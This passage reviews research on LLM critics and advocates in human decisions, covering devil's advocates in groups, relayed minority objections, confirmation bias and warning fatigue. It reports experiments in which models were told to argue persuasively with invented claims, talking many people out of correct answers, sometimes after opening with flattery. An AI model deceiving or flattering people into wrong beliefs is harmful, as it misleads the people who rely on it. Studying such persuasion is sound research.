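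In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as an openly labelled devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI system's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI system throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points for yes-or-no decisions, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047). Even if none of the four versions had any effect, about one experiment in six would produce a result at least this strong.

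The gain also came mainly from the cases where groups needed it least. Chiang and colleagues had trained the AI system on data that included no Black defendants with few prior offences, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. No version of the advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. The advocate's prompt contained the prediction but nothing about how the system had been trained, so the advocate had no information about which predictions were most likely to be wrong.

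Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. GPT-3.5's arguments may have been too weak to change members' minds, or being contradicted may have made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the group than when it opposed the AI system.

The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for groups whose advocate criticised the AI system only at the start. They also found their teammates' contributions less precise and less useful than groups with no advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument was uncomfortable. A company that chose among these critics by users' ratings of their own performance would probably reject the only one that helped them decide more accurately.

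*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues found a similar conflict. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer led to more correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but users liked those designs least. Both results fit the preference for affirming advice that Cheng and colleagues measured.

Criticism doesn't always make people unhappy, though. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contract partner. The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the briefings steered the seniors and the junior towards different choices. In one condition, GPT-4o questioned the emerging consensus after about every eight messages, in a deliberately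 gentle style.

| Average rating out of 7 | Without the model | With the model | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 | yes |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 5.31 | 5.89 | yes |
| Psychological safety | 5.38 | 5.65 | no |
| Mental workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | no |

Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without being punished or excluded. Juniors felt much less safe than seniors in both conditions, although one junior said the model's objections had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were any better.

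A model can also relay a person's sincere objection instead of inventing one. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a junior member privately sends an objection to the model, which rewords it and posts it as its own. If no message arrives, the model writes a counterargument. The paper does not report a trial of the system.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested this kind of relay with 96 people in 24 groups. The relay increased the junior members' participation but lowered their psychological safety and satisfaction, while counterarguments written by the model alone increased satisfaction. The study measured psychological safety, engagement, satisfaction and workload, so it doesn't show whether either approach improves decisions.

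The relay also has a drawback for the seniors. To protect the junior, it hides whether an objection came from a person or the model. The seniors may then dismiss a colleague's real concern as another automatic counterargument, and they lose the evidence that someone in the room has seen a problem.

### Arguments for both answers

People often know an AI's answer before they check it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can then undermine the check. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reading a case for each answer would help.

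Their first study had 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct on three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

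| | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Participants' first guesses | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The 4-point advantage from reading both arguments was not significant. Participants who read both moved less towards the model's answer and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their stated probabilities scored worse overall. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model usually being right, which improves the scores of people who confidently defer to it.

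Simple deference is hard to beat for the same reason. By the earlier break-even rule, people do better than a model that is right 75% of the time only if the share of its wrong answers they correct is more than three times the share of its right answers they fail to accept. The study's figures imply that participants ended up right in about 38% of the cases where the model was wrong and failed to adopt its answer in about 18% of the cases where it was right, a ratio of about 2.1. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not well enough to beat deference. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 19.

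People in the second study had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 about what to check in its answer.

The list of suggested questions did not help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The list made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but made no difference when it was wrong. Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better questions might have worked.

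Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have taken any fact that supported part of the reasoning as support for the conclusion. Writing down a first guess did not prevent this, nor did the $15 bonus that later participants received for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one, but two others did worse than almost everyone. The group is too small to show that people should research a question before looking at the AI's answer, but its results make the idea worth testing.

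Opposing arguments may have helped readers more than the list of questions did because they gave readers a rival explanation to compare with the model's. With only a list, readers have to find that explanation themselves, and those who already trust the model may not look very hard. This is only a guess, since the two studies also differed in their participants, models and procedures.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The gain from working together may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that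 no longer helps once the model knows everything they do.

### Talking people out of right answers

A false objection harms readers when it persuades them to give up something correct. Reviewers working with CriticGPT, for instance, reported more bugs that did not exist than those working alone did. Jones and colleagues measured this kind of harm more directly, although their model was an advisor with an assigned side rather than a critic looking for faults.

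In the main experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with a model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, making false claims if necessary. Over the first four conversations, the model built up a track record, such as being right every time or wrong every time. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

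The third experiment, with 420 students and GPT-4.5, was the hardest test for the model. In the last conversation, it argued against whichever of their correct answers each participant had been most sure of. Average confidence in these answers was 95%. Other participants saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

| Format and earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
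|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Across all the conversations, 42% of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People who received feedback learned to discount an advisor that had been wrong four times, but people without feedback did not. The always-wrong advisor's apparent advantage without feedback (48% to 38%) is within the noise. The second experiment, on questions people were unsure about, had the same result. Without feedback, the model persuaded people about 90% of the time regardless of its record.

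Participants had some awareness of the model's mistakes. In the second experiment, those with an always-wrong advisor said afterwards that it had been wrong more often than those with an always-right advisor said of theirs, but they didn't act on that impression. Participants also had high trust from the start, so they needed evidence of errors before they became cautious.

How easily readers can find out whether a critique was right depends on the work being critiqued. A programmer can run a test and know within minutes. The bakery owner can check the objection about December against last year's sales, but she may never learn whether a warning about customer loyalty was justified. A record of which objections turned out to be right would supply some of the missing feedback, at least for the objections that someone eventually checks.

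Conversations with Jones and colleagues' advisor misled 42% of people, while bare hints misled only 17%. Giving reasons had a different effect on models in Chang and Geng's experiments, where a specific critique led them to abandon fewer right answers than a bare statement that they were wrong. The difference may be that Jones and colleagues' advisor was free to invent its reasons. A sincere but mistaken critic would probably mislead fewer people, so the 42% figure is better treated as a warning than as an estimate for ordinary reviews.

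The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors and gave everyone feedback. On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded in 78% of cases when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that was not quite significant. For humans, the figures were 65% and 33%. If a critic as persuasive as GPT-5 contradicted every answer it saw, then by the earlier break-even rule it would help only people who were right less than 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.63), or about 55%, of the time, and would reduce the accuracy of anyone who was right more often.

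Confidence partly protected people who were right. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a person with the right answer had an 82% chance of being talked out of it if they were 50% confident, and a 60% chance if they were 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, confidence made little difference to how often they gave way. False objections are therefore most dangerous to unsure readers, who also have the most reason to ask for a critique.

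Across the four experiments, models that were challenged gave up their assigned side in 8% of the conversations where that side was wrong. All of these cases came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 never gave up its side in 702 conversations. If a critic withdraws an objection under questioning, the objection was probably mistaken, but a critic that stands firm may just be following its instructions better.

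People were more likely to end up agreeing with the model when it flattered them in its first message, even after the researchers accounted for how each person had begun the conversation. This correlation can't show that the flattery persuaded anyone, but a critique that opens with praise for the owner's careful thinking deserves the same checks as a blunt one.

### Warnings that people stop reading

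Too many warnings can harm readers in the opposite way, by causing warning fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts without reading them because so many earlier ones were wrong or trivial. Both experiments on model advocates in groups found signs of it. In Chiang and colleagues' study, the advocate sometimes repeated itself, and one group decided to ignore it. A member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A senior participant told Lee and colleagues that the model had been a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on. Neither study counted how many objections people skipped.

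Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment comes closer to measuring warning fatigue. When GPT-5 had been right in all four earlier conversations, it persuaded people 90% of the time on the last question. When it had been right in only two, it persuaded them 55% of the time. The model was right about half of these last questions, so the loss of trust probably led people to reject some good advice. The experiment measures distrust after known mistakes, which is only part of warning fatigue. People may also tire of objections that are correct but trivial.

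A critic's useful detection rate is therefore its detection rate multiplied by the share of its objections that readers check, if they check right and wrong ones equally often. When 10 answers in 100 are faulty, the invented critic from earlier raises 9 right objections and 13.5 wrong ones. On the same answers, a quieter critic that detects 60% of faults and objects to 2% of sound answers raises 6 right objections and 1.8 wrong ones. If readers check 80% of the quieter critic's objections, they find 4.8 faults. To find more than that with the first critic, they must check more than 53% of its much longer list. If they check a third of that list, they find 3 faults.

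Feedback protects readers from a persuasive critic that is often wrong, but it also leads them to ignore that critic when it is right. Recording how often the critic is right about each kind of objection might reduce the second problem. If the bakery owner's critic is usually right about arithmetic and usually wrong about tax, she can keep reading its comments on arithmetic and ask for evidence before acting on the rest.
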